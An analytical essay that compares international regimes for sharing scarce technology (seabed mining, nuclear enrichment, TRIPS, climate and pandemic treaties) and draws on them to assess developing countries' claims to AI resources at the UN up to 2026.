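Ronald Reagan ordered a review of the negotiations soon after taking office in 1981. In January 1982 he said the United States needed a treaty with rules that would not deter mining, assured access for companies, voting that reflected each country's economic interests and contributions, and no compulsory transfer of private technology. He also objected that later amendments could bind the United States without its consent. The conference made some changes, but not enough to satisfy him. On 30 April it adopted the Convention by 130 votes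 to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it. In July Reagan announced that the United States would not sign. Britain and West Germany did not sign either.

The objection to amendments is hard to answer. Part XI, the Convention's chapter on the seabed, provided for a review conference some years after mining began. If that conference could not reach agreement, three quarters of the parties could eventually change the system for everyone, including those that had invested in the old one. Few governments would accept that in a treaty about their own industries. The objection to technology transfer is weaker, since the buyer would pay a commercial price, but the owner would lose the right to refuse a sale at a price set by an arbitrator. The Convention also capped seabed production to protect producers on land, such as Zambia and Zaire, which meant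 higher metal prices for importers like the United States.

Developing countries replied that the deal was a package. The maritime powers had got navigation rules they wanted, and earlier American governments had proposed the parallel system. But the United States could already license its own companies to mine the seabed under a 1980 law. It then agreed with other industrial countries to respect each other's sites, so it could protect its miners from its closest competitors without the Authority's permission.

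By the end of the 1980s, almost all the countries that had ratified the convention were developing countries. Iceland and Yugoslavia were exceptions. They were about to get an Authority that did not include the countries with the money and equipment to mine the seabed.

### What the 1994 agreement removed

The UN Secretary-General began informal talks in 1990, which led to the United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994). The agreement prevails where it conflicts with Part XI, although its title suggests that it only implements it. The table shows the main changes.

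| Subject | 1982 Convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Companies must license it to the Enterprise if the market does not supply it | The Enterprise buys on the open market or finds a partner; the Authority may ask companies and their governments to cooperate |
| The Enterprise's money | Members lend or guarantee the cost of a first mine | Members owe it nothing |
| The Enterprise's start | Its own operations | The Authority's secretariat does its work; first mines only as joint ventures |
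| Council votes | Two thirds, three quarters or consensus, by subject | Two thirds, unless a majority in any one chamber objects |
| Production | A ceiling to protect mines on land | No ceiling; trade rules apply and limit subsidies |
| Review | A conference could change the system for all | The conference goes; changes follow the ordinary amendment rules |
| Reserved sites | One for each private site | Kept, but the company that surveyed a site gets the first chance to be the Enterprise's partner there |

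The chambers gave the industrial countries the protection they had wanted. Four Council members come from the largest consumers or importers of the minerals and four from the largest investors in seabed mining. Each group votes as a separate chamber, so three countries in either group can block a decision. One of the consumers' seats is reserved for the United States, if it wants it, because it had the largest economy when the Convention entered into force. Four major exporters form a third chamber. The developing countries elected to represent special interests or their regions form a fourth, so they too can block decisions. But if the Authority's technical commission recommends a company's application, the Council can refuse it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber.

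Mexico had been the third country to ratify the Convention, in 1983. When the UN General Assembly took up the new agreement in July 1994, Mexico's delegate welcomed it as the end of a process that Mexico had helped to promote, according to the Assembly's record. The agreement kept the common heritage principle, the reserved sites and the prospect of payments, but the claim to receive was again roughly what it had been in 1974, a request for cooperation.

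Much of the agreement was written to bring in the United States, which still has not joined. The United States signed it on 29 July 1994, a day after it was adopted, and the president sent it to the U.S. Senate together with the Convention, but the Senate has never approved either.

### Seabed mining in 2026

Pardo had asked what seabed minerals companies could mine within a decade. Almost sixty years after his speech, the Authority is still writing the rules for commercial mining. By 2025 it had issued about thirty exploration contracts and none for exploitation, and the Enterprise has never mined anything.

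Some reserved sites have been used, though perhaps not as the G77 intended. Nauru and Tonga each sponsored a company to explore a reserved site in the Pacific, and both companies belong to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The sponsoring states expect fees and some training. Annex III requires a developing country to have effective control of any company that applies for a reserved site, and critics doubt that a small state controls a subsidiary whose money and engineers come from abroad.

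In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause of the 1994 agreement that gave the Council two years to finish its rules, but the Council missed the deadline. In April 2025 Donald Trump told American officials to speed up permits under the 1980 law. The Metals Company, which already held contracts through the Authority, applied for a permit through an American subsidiary, for an area of the Pacific that the Authority regards as part of the common heritage. The United States, which never joined the Authority, had therefore offered miners a way to bypass it.

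Other governments want to slow down. The Government of Malta's *ISA31 General Statement* (2026), delivered at the Authority in July, repeats its call for a "precautionary pause" and warns against a "premature rush to commercial exploitation". Malta voted against a moratorium in 1969. It now cites gaps in scientific knowledge and damage to the ocean, which the sponsors of the 1969 text hardly mentioned.

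### The Baruch Plan

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium with 3 to 5 percent of this isotope and bombs need about 90 percent, but the same plant can produce either. A country that can enrich its own fuel therefore has much of what it needs to make a weapon. Reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, raises the same problem.

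In March 1946 a group of American officials and scientists, under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, concluded that inspection alone could not separate peaceful from military nuclear work. They proposed an international authority that would own or control the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant. Countries could carry out safer activities, such as research with small reactors, under licence. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that none could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its territory.

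Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the UN in June. He added penalties for violations and barred permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to escape them. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock once the system was working.

The Soviet Union objected above all to that order, because under the American plan everyone else would open their mines and laboratories while the United States still had its bombs. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls afterwards. He later added that the Soviet Union could not count on the goodwill of the majority that would run the authority, and that international ownership would let outsiders interfere in its economy. American officials thought that a ban without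 controls would disarm only the states that obeyed it. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, which they tested in 1949, so it is doubtful that Stalin would have accepted any version of the plan.

Few developing countries had a say. The UN's atomic energy commission had twelve members, and in December 1946 ten of them, including Brazil, China, Egypt and Mexico, voted for a report based on the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Brazil, which had large deposits of thorium, still had reservations. Its delegate, Admiral Álvaro Alberto, resisted international ownership of ores inside Brazil and wanted nuclear technology in exchange for minerals. India made a related complaint ten years later, during the talks that set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Homi Bhabha, the head of its nuclear programme, said inspections would fall on countries that asked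 for help, while the great powers ran their own programmes without inspections.

### The "inalienable right"

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, left nuclear plants in national hands. States that had exploded a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons, and all other members promised not to acquire any. The drafters included article IV to win the consent of these other states.

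The first paragraph of Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". States are therefore free to build their own civilian nuclear programmes, provided they keep their commitments on nuclear weapons. In the second paragraph, all parties undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. This gives states a claim under a binding treaty to receive such help, and the paragraph does not mention commercial terms. But suppliers judge how much exchange is possible, and they have often excluded enrichment technology.

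The treaty does not mention enrichment. Iran and many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries outside the Cold War blocs, hold that the right to nuclear energy includes the whole process of making fuel. American governments have usually answered that it does not extend to every related technology. The wording favours the first reading, because "production" without an exception would normally cover fuel. It gives less support to a state suspected of seeking weapons, since the right depends on peaceful purposes and a country can run peaceful reactors without enriching uranium itself.

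The "inalienable" right has also been less absolute in practice than the word suggests. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel at home, in return for access to American nuclear technology. It kept its rights under article IV but promised not to use some of them. The agreement also lets it ask for new terms if the United States offers another Middle Eastern country a better deal.

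### Enrichment plans and the fuel bank

India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Suppliers tightened their rules, and over the next decade the IAEA studied regional fuel centres and international stores of plutonium. It also set up a committee on assured supply, which met from 1980 to 1987 without reaching agreement. Suppliers wanted stricter guarantees before they promised supply, but buyers wanted that promise first.

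Mohamed ElBaradei, the Egyptian lawyer who led the IAEA, revived the idea in 2003. He proposed restricting enrichment and reprocessing to plants under multinational control. In his fuller version, this control would apply first to new plants and later to existing national ones, including those of the nuclear powers. In February 2004, George W. Bush proposed instead that suppliers refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any country that did not already have a working plant. Countries that gave up the technology would get a reliable supply of fuel at a reasonable price. Bush's plan would let countries with enrichment plants keep them, while the others would continue to buy their fuel.

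The Non-Aligned Movement opposed any plan that would limit article IV, and insisted that each country's choices about its fuel had to be respected. The restriction was harder to accept because it would add to an existing inequality, under which the nuclear powers had kept their bombs and had promised in article VI to negotiate on disarmament. Some members also had practical interests. South Africa, for example, had enriched uranium before and did not want to rule out doing so again. Brazil and Argentina, which were not members, had enrichment programmes of their own. Richer countries such as Canada and Australia resisted too, because they export uranium and wanted to keep the option of enriching it before selling it.

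Iran also argued from experience. Under the Shah it lent about $1 billion to Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, and held an indirect 10 percent stake. Iran cancelled its contracts after the 1979 revolution but later asked for its share of the fuel. France refused, and the dispute ended in 1991 with a financial settlement and no uranium for Iran. French officials had some grounds to say that Iran had broken the arrangement first, but Iranian diplomats have cited the case ever since as proof that owning a share in a foreign plant does not guarantee a supply of fuel. In 2025 American and Iranian negotiators discussed a regional enrichment consortium, and one obstacle was whether any enrichment would take place in Iran.

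The plan that succeeded was much less demanding. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, offered the IAEA $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a fuel bank, a stock of enriched uranium, if governments added $100 million. The United States, the European Union, Norway, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates supplied most of the rest. The IAEA's governing board approved the bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. The board stated in its decision that the bank does not diminish any country's right to build its own enrichment plant.

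Since 2019 the bank has held up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metal plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan, enough to run one large reactor for about three years. A country can buy from it at the market price if a political dispute cuts off its fuel, it cannot find another seller, and IAEA inspectors have no outstanding concerns about its programme. The IAEA's Director General decides whether a country meets these conditions, so it does not have to win a vote during a crisis.

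The bank adds some security for small nuclear programmes, but it does little to stop enrichment from spreading, since countries can use it without renouncing enrichment. A year earlier, Russia had offered a similar reserve on its own territory, also without that condition, and eight board members voted against it. Some of them may have changed their minds because the IAEA itself would own the bank's stock, or because of another year of diplomacy.

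### Why they supported one and resisted the other

| | Seabed, 1982 | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Enrichment plans, 2003–04 | Fuel bank, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the technology | Companies from a few industrial countries, none yet mining | The United States, with Britain and Canada as wartime partners | About ten states with working plants | The same states |
| Votes | One each in the Assembly; a mixed Council | A majority, with no veto over penalties | No settled plan; the IAEA's board favours advanced nuclear states in filling some seats | The board approves the rules; the Director General applies them |
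| Same rule for all | Yes | In the end, but the United States disarms last | Not under Bush; eventually under ElBaradei | Nobody gives anything up |
| Supply | A surveyed site, start-up money and technology | Plants in many countries, under the authority | Promises from suppliers | A physical stock, for emergencies |
| Developing countries | The G77 in favour | Few present; most of those voted yes | The Non-Aligned Movement opposed | None opposed; some abstained |

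Timing may explain the difference between the two cases better than who held the technology, since in both a few industrial countries had it and most developing countries did not. No company was mining the deep seabed in 1969, so a common rule would have stopped everyone before anyone had a lead. By 2003, however, a ban on new enrichment plants would have preserved the lead of the countries that already had them.

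Votes attracted developing countries to the seabed regime but did not keep them in it. In 1994 developing countries agreed to let small groups of industrial countries block decisions in the Council, and most still stayed or joined. The same Convention gives every coastal state control over resources out to 200 nautical miles, which was worth far more to most of them than seabed nodules. Since they were never offered the seabed regime separately, their support for it is weaker evidence that they favoured pooling than it seems.

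Equal treatment explains more of the enrichment dispute, but it does not explain why more than 180 states accepted the most unequal rule of all by agreeing not to have nuclear weapons that five others may keep. These states benefited because their neighbours made the same commitment, and they received the rights in article IV in return. An additional ban on enrichment would have taken back some of those rights. India, which never joined the treaty, rejected even the original bargain as discriminatory.

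Offers of supply seem to matter most to countries that want the product more than an industry of their own. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment once it had a firm offer of reactors and fuel, with protection against a neighbour getting better terms. Brazil had its own enrichment programme to defend, and no fuel guarantee would have replaced it.

The cases also differ in location. The deep seabed lies outside every country, so a developing country that agreed to pool it gave up nothing within its borders. Uranium mines and enrichment plants are on national territory, where states claimed full permanent sovereignty in the 1974 texts. Brazil's reservations in 1946 support this explanation, because Brazil did not want to hand over its ores even though the Baruch Plan would have applied to every country's. Data centres are also on national territory, so frontier AI is more like enrichment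 than seabed mining in this respect.

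## Technology clauses in trade, climate and health treaties

As Correa had warned, technology transfer moved to the trade negotiations. In 1994, governments adopted TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, while UNCTAD was still consulting them about the code. Governments also wrote technology clauses into treaties on climate change and, in 2025, on pandemics. The main clauses use "shall" where the 1974 Charter used only "should", but they mostly require governments to encourage others to transfer technology.

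| Clause | Who owes it | What they owe | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPS, article 66.2 (1994) | Developed WTO members, to the least developed | "Incentives" for their companies and institutions to transfer technology | Another member could bring a WTO complaint |
| Climate convention, article 4.5 (1992) | Developed countries on a list | "All practicable steps" to promote, facilitate and finance transfer, "as appropriate" | No penalty, but developing countries may do less |
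| Paris Agreement, article 10 (2015) | All parties | Stronger "cooperative action"; support from an unnamed giver | A committee that cannot punish |
| WTO vaccine decision (2022) | Nobody | Nothing; it eases the use of vaccine patents without consent | Does not arise |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement, article 11 (2025) | Each party, "as appropriate" | To promote transfer "as mutually agreed" | Non-binding recommendations, once in force |

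### TRIPS

Under TRIPS, WTO members must protect patents for at least twenty years and must also protect trade secrets and other intellectual property. A member that fails to do so can face a complaint and eventually trade sanctions. Many developing countries had weaker laws and accepted the stricter rules partly to get better access to rich countries' markets. The WTO acknowledges on its website that developing countries also saw technology transfer as part of the bargain, according to *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?* (Moon, 2008).

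Article 7 of TRIPS makes technology transfer an objective. Protecting intellectual property "should contribute" to innovation and to spreading technology, to the advantage of both producers and users. Lawyers can use this to interpret the rest of the agreement, but it does not oblige members to do anything. Under Article 8, governments may protect public health and may need to stop practices that "adversely affect the international transfer of technology", as long as their measures are consistent with the rest of TRIPS. The quoted wording is close to the test the G77 wanted in the UNCTAD code.

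The only real duty to promote technology transfer is in article 66.2 of the TRIPS Agreement. Developed members "shall provide incentives to enterprises and institutions" to encourage transfer to the least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest states. India and Brazil are not in that category, so they can claim nothing under the article. The duty binds governments, and companies may ignore the incentives.

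A least developed country could bring a WTO dispute against a developed one for breaching article 66.2 of TRIPS. None had done so by 2008, and Moon thought it unclear how such a case would end, because TRIPS defines neither "developed country" nor "technology transfer". Winning might not help much, since the usual remedy is to restrict trade with the loser, and a very poor country buys too little for this to do the loser much harm.

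Reporting began only after Haiti asked for information in 1998. Moon read all 56 reports that developed members had submitted by 2007 and coded the 292 programmes in them. Only 90 programmes targeted least developed WTO members. Of those, 64, or 22 percent of the 292, involved technology transfer, under a generous definition that counted even support for primary education. Ireland reported that it was not involved in technology transfer but that its aid for basic needs helped countries benefit from technology transfer by others. Only Sweden directly attributed a programme to article 66.2.

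Moon counted the incentives governments reported, not the technology transferred, and had no figures from before TRIPS for comparison, so the results cannot establish that the article had no effect. But governments had good reason to list anything that might qualify, so 22 percent is probably an overestimate. A follow-up, *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs* (Moon, 2011), still found little evidence of incentives beyond business as usual. As late as 2018, the least developed countries were asking the other members to discuss what "incentives" means (LDC Group, 2018).

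TRIPS also gave these countries more time to comply. Article 66.1 exempted them from most of the agreement for ten years, and WTO members have since extended the exemption to 2034. Until then they are largely free to copy foreign inventions at home, though few have the factories to do it.

### The climate and ozone treaties

The climate convention goes further than TRIPS because it requires developed countries to "finance" technology transfer as well as encourage it. Article 4.5 also requires them to support developing countries' own technological capacities. But each government decides for itself which steps are "practicable" and how much finance is "appropriate". Article 4.7 adds some pressure, since how far developing countries carry out their own commitments will depend on whether developed countries provide the money and technology. Developing countries would find it awkward to threaten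 to do less, because they are often the ones climate change hurts most.

The duty is vaguer in the Paris Agreement. Under article 10, all parties "shall strengthen cooperative action" on technology and developing countries are to get support, but the article does not specify who must provide it. The Technology Mechanism serves both climate treaties. It has a policy committee and a centre that answers developing countries' requests for technical help, but it cannot order anyone to grant a licence.

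In 2013 Ecuador proposed that the WTO consider shorter patents on certain climate technologies and open licensing of publicly funded climate research, according to Third World Network (TWN). Members did not adopt the proposal. *Assessing Reporting Obligations under TRIPS Article 66.2*, a Lund University text, found that the biodiversity convention was still some way from generating substantial technology transfer more than fifteen years after its adoption, and that the climate convention was in a similar position.

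The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, had better results. China and India joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund, paid for by industrial countries, to cover developing countries' extra costs of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. The fund has since spent several billion dollars, much of it on converting factories. Under this treaty, developing countries gave up a technology and received funding to help replace it. The problem was also unusually manageable, because it involved few chemicals and substitutes were becoming available.

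### What "mutually agreed" means for a buyer

Even with the ozone fund, a buyer had to find a willing seller. In the 1990s an Indian company wanted to make HFC-134a, a refrigerant that does not harm the ozone layer. According to Jayashree Watal, a former Indian trade negotiator, the company thought a fair price for the technology was between $2 million and $8 million, but the holder asked for $25 million. Alternatively, the company could give the holder a majority stake in a joint venture or accept limits on exports. The company eventually developed its own process.

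When a treaty provides for technology transfer on mutually agreed terms, the holder of a technology may decide whether to sell, to whom, at what price and with what restrictions. The holder's government meets its obligation by encouraging a deal, even if none follows, so no government had broken its commitments. Under such terms, the buyer still faces the bargaining problem that Vaitsos described in the 1970s.

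Suppliers have several reasons to insist on it. A company cannot take know-how back once a competitor has learned it. It may also fear that forced sales would bring too little return on its research. And much know-how is not written down, so engineers may have to spend months teaching it in the buyer's factory, and a company acting under orders can hand over the documents but teach badly. This last reason is the hardest to answer, because it applies even if the buyer deserves the technology. It does not justify every price, though, and a supplier that only wants to keep a monopoly will use the same phrase.

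### The COVID-19 patent decision

In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend parts of TRIPS for the duration of the pandemic. The WHO had already set up a pool through which companies could share COVID-19 technology, but vaccine manufacturers ignored it. The lawyer Ellen 't Hoen recounts this in Medicines Law & Policy's *Transfer of technology and know-how for the production of pandemic-related health products* (2025).

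WTO members took until 17 June 2022 to agree on a much narrower decision. It concerns compulsory licences, by which a government lets someone use a patent without the owner's consent, normally in return for payment. TRIPS already allowed them, but mainly to supply the home market. For five years, the decision lets eligible developing countries export more of the COVID-19 vaccines they make under these licences. It does not cover treatments, for which 't Hoen thinks compulsory licences would have been much more useful. Members were supposed to decide within six months whether to include treatments, but they never reached a decision.

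The decision also leaves out know-how. A patent describes an invention but seldom contains everything a factory needs to make a vaccine reliably. Moderna, an American vaccine company, had promised in 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, so they were not the immediate obstacle to copying its vaccine. Afrigen, a South African company in a WHO programme, set out to reproduce the vaccine from published information without Moderna's help. By early 2022 it had made laboratory quantities but was still a long way from an approved product in large supply. In terms of the four claims, Afrigen had some freedom to build, but nobody had met its claim to receive.

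### The Pandemic Agreement and one word

Technology transfer then nearly prevented agreement on a pandemic treaty at the WHO. In April 2025 the European Union, with Germany pressing hardest, wanted to define transfer as "voluntary and on mutually agreed terms". Developing countries refused. The Global Observatory's *How the Landmark Pandemic Agreement Addresses Technology Transfer* (2025) explains that they wanted to keep the option of compelling transfer if voluntary transfer fell short, and feared that the definition would add to the pressure they already faced not to use compulsory licences. According to the Graduate Institute's *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025), negotiators worked for 24 hours and broke off on 12 April with only this article unsettled. They finished in the early hours of 16 April.

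Technology transfer takes place "as mutually agreed", which a compromise footnote defines as "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms", without prejudice to the parties' rights and obligations under other international agreements. "Willingly undertaken" is hard to distinguish from "voluntary", but developing countries gained the reference to other agreements, which leaves compulsory licensing under TRIPS intact. Article 11.4 also requires the parties to respect one another's use of such licences where it is consistent with TRIPS.

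The rest of article 11, as published by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), is cautious. Governments must take measures to make licences more available for health technologies they own, "where and as feasible". They must encourage private owners to do the same and to charge developing-country manufacturers reasonable royalties or none during a pandemic emergency. An attempt to let countries compel access to trade secrets across borders failed. A government can order a company to disclose a process only if the company is on its territory. Only Germany can compel a company in Germany, for example, and Germany was among the governments that resisted compulsion.

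't Hoen calls the result a "proverbial half glass". Third World Resurgence, a magazine critical of the outcome, stresses that the footnote qualifies every reference to transfer, so no country is guaranteed any. Both are right about the text, which protects a power that developing countries already had but gives them no new power over suppliers. The body that reviews how governments carry out the agreement will be "non-punitive" and can only make recommendations. A WHO committee approved the agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The United States, which has the largest drug market, took no part in the final talks and has since left the WHO.

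### A share of the vaccines

The firmest promise in the Pandemic Agreement concerns finished products such as vaccines. Article 12 provides for a system in which countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would make 20 percent of its production available to the WHO, at least half of that as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute the products according to public health risk and need. Manufacturers would owe this share under binding contracts, a much more definite commitment than anything in article 11.

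The system does not exist yet. Governments left its details to an annex that they must adopt before countries can sign the agreement, which then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025). Governments missed the first deadline for the annex, in May 2026, and extended it by a year.

One of the main disputes is over contracts. In December 2025 more than 80 countries, mostly from Africa and a wider group of developing countries, proposed standard contracts that would bind users from the moment they got access to a pathogen. According to Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, the EU and other industrialized countries objected that full obligations at the start of research could slow it down, burden small companies and drive users to other sources. The African countries also want states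 that provide pathogens to keep control of samples and raw data, while the EU would build on existing laboratories and databases.

Developing countries have leverage here that they lacked in the technology talks, because they have pathogens that researchers need. James Love, who runs an advocacy group on access to medicines, doubts that this leverage is reliable. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), a briefing note for the negotiators, he argues that companies can often get a pathogen elsewhere and that tracing who used which sample may be impractical. Love would instead impose the obligations when governments authorise products and allow their sale, since manufacturers cannot avoid that step. The drawback is that the countries with the largest markets would have to enforce a rule that mostly benefits others.

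After two weeks of talks in November 2026, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Governments now aim to finish the annex by May 2027.

### Did markets do more?

One response to this record is that technology has never spread through treaties. It spreads when companies sell machines, build factories abroad and license technology to partners, and when engineers change jobs and competitors copy each other. On this view, a developing country should protect patents, welcome investors and train its people.

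There is some evidence for the part about patents. Lee Branstetter, Raymond Fisman and Fritz Foley studied American multinationals in sixteen countries that strengthened their patent laws between 1982 and 1999, including Brazil, China and Thailand. They compared what subsidiaries paid their parent companies for technology before and after each reform. Royalties rose, by more than 20 percent where the parent relied heavily on patents. The subsidiaries' spending on research rose too, which suggests that they received some new technology and were not just paying more for the same know-how. However, the study covers transfers inside companies, and none of the sixteen was a least developed country.

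Arnaud de la Tour, Matthieu Glachant and Yann Ménière found that Chinese companies learned to make solar panels mainly through the market, by buying production equipment from abroad and hiring Chinese executives who had trained there. Their cheap panels have since done more for poor countries' access to solar power than article 4.5 of the climate convention.

Copying has also worked, but it often depended on weak patents. India granted no patents on medicines as products from the early 1970s until 2005, when TRIPS required it to start. In that period its companies became expert at copying other firms' drugs. In 2001 one of them, Cipla, offered a year's HIV treatment for $350, when the branded drugs cost more than $10,000. Anyone who thinks copying spread technology therefore has a reason to object to TRIPS as well as to doubt transfer duties.

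Moon expected markets to bring little technology to the poorest countries without extra incentives. *Panel Policy Answers Needed To Boost Technology Transfer To LDCs* (Saez, 2008) reports that a Geneva panel attributed the lack of transfer partly to companies' reluctance to trade with or invest in these countries and partly to the countries' limited ability to absorb technology. Article 66.2 was meant for these cases. Its poor results are weak evidence against compulsory transfer, because it does not compel companies to transfer anything. Governments removed the one strong duty on companies to transfer technology, which applied to seabed miners, before anyone had mined.

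Some governments have imposed technology transfer requirements themselves. China long required foreign carmakers to form joint ventures with local companies to build cars there. Jie Bai, Panle Barwick, Shengmao Cao and Shanjun Li found that the local partners' own models came to share the strengths of the foreign partner's cars more than other Chinese models did. But the researchers attributed most of the improvement in Chinese cars to other causes, and found that workers and parts suppliers also carried knowledge between companies. China could impose this condition because carmakers wanted access to its market, and few developing countries can apply such pressure alone.

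### The right to science

Individuals have a separate claim to technology that predates the New International Economic Order. Romano's *The Origins of the Right to Science* traces it to a draft that a committee of American jurists adopted in Rio de Janeiro on 31 December 1945. The claim entered the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and then article 15 of the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which recognizes a right to benefit from scientific progress.

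Article 13 of the 1974 Charter gives "every State" a right to benefit from science, similar to the right the Covenant gives individuals. If a government obtained a new medicine and reserved it for the army, the state would have benefited as the Charter requires, but each patient would still have a claim under the Covenant, primarily against that government. However, states may realise many of the Covenant's rights gradually, as their resources allow.

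The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the expert body that supervises the Covenant, interpreted the right in *General comment No. 25* (2020). Its interpretation carries weight but does not bind states. The committee considers that people have a right to take part in science as well as to receive its results. It says governments must, as a priority, ensure access to applications critical to health and other economic, social and cultural rights, and should use compulsory licences when people cannot otherwise get essential medicines. It also says developed states should help fund science in developing countries, make research results affordable there and regulate their own multinationals' conduct abroad.

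The priority duty covers only applications of science that other rights depend on. A person could use it to demand an AI system that diagnoses disease, if that system became critical to health care. Demanding the most capable general system would be harder, even though the committee defines the "quality" of science by the most advanced and generally accepted knowledge of the time. The committee also thinks that advising poor states to do only applied science widens the gap between countries, which supports building research capacity in those states.

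Limits on the right must have a basis in law, promote the general welfare and be the least restrictive way to achieve their aim. The committee requires an especially strong justification for limiting the content of research. A ban on developing certain AI systems would have to meet that standard, though the committee also holds that managing AI and other emerging technologies effectively requires global regulation.

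Courts have had little chance to work out what the right requires in practice. The committee considers it enforceable and wants states to provide remedies. In the Americas, people can also invoke an earlier version of it before the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, even against the United States, which denies that this version is legally binding. Romano knew of no petition that had invoked it.

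## How developing countries state their claims to AI

When developing countries ask for AI at the UN, they speak mainly as states, as they did in 1974, and say little about the individual's right to science. Between 2023 and 2026 they asked for training, computing power, money and a part in decisions far more often than for a right to build the most advanced systems themselves.

### From Havana to the Security Council

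The G77's leaders held a summit on science and technology in Havana in September 2023, ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their declaration supports open-source technology but, as Digital Watch's *Havana declaration* points out, never mentions AI. The leaders were more specific about medicine, where they wanted transfers of know-how so that developing countries could make their own drugs, vaccines and diagnostics, according to Prensa Latina (2023).

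In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311 on AI without a vote. China drafted it, and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it. The resolution encourages countries to help one another with training and technical assistance, and calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. The call for a non-discriminatory environment probably reflects China's objections to American limits on chip sales, though the resolution does not mention those limits.

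In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. They committed to forming partnerships that would give developing countries better access to open models, training data and computing power. They also agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every state.

The strongest claim to build AI came from outside the UN. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group that Brazil, Russia, India and China founded and South Africa later joined, called "Digital Sovereignty and the Right to Development" central to AI governance. They supported every country's right to make its own rules for AI and develop its own research capacity. They added a right to "foster technological autonomy and innovation" (quoted in The Guardian Nigeria's *BRICS leaders seek governance framework for inclusive access to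 AI*). D’Auria, writing for Brazil's BRICS website, summed this up as a right to "benefit from, develop, and utilize" AI. A country could do all of that by adapting existing models to its own languages, without training a frontier system.

Later that month China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, provisionally based in Shanghai. China said it would coordinate rules and help developing countries. Members could keep developing AI on their own, so the organisation would not pool their development work.

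India held the next large meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. By 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed its declaration, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). They recognised the importance of affordable access to AI resources, so that all countries could "develop, adopt and deploy AI". Like the 1974 Declaration's principle on technology, this statement does not specify who must provide the access. The summit declaration's principles are also voluntary, as CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) notes.

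The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from more than 160 countries. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 (2026), called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The bloc wanted lasting support for universities, research centres and regulators, as well as technology transfer, computing capacity and money. It expected the next divide to be over "the capacity to shape technology", which included developing AI, governing it and adapting it to each country.

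The G77 asked only for "voluntary" financing, so a rich country could refuse to pay without breaking any commitment. An earlier G77 statement had sought technology transfer "on concessional and preferential terms", which is close to the "improved terms" of 1974. The July statement specifies no terms for transfer.

*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), an analysis of the speeches by three legal scholars, found that universal access to AI was the one recurring theme that could produce commitments. The speakers were divided on human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, but the G77 statement that Uruguay read out does not mention human rights. The analysis also found very little in the speeches about a forum that could keep AI development from threatening peace or security.

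China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, defined digital sovereignty as countries' freedom to choose AI products for themselves without pressure to take sides, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides* (2026). This definition concerns countries' freedom as buyers, which suits a government whose companies have AI products to sell.

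António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in Shanghai later in July that "every nation needs a seat at the table". UN News' *Guterres* (2026) reports that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a training network and that he would soon make recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. In February he had suggested a $3 billion target for the fund. The largest AI data centres cost tens of billions of dollars each, so a fund of that size could pay for courses and shared computing time but not for a frontier laboratory.

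At the Security Council's session on AI in September 2026, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, said that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She also objected to their being given standards that they had too little part in writing. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations had raised AI at the UN that year, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

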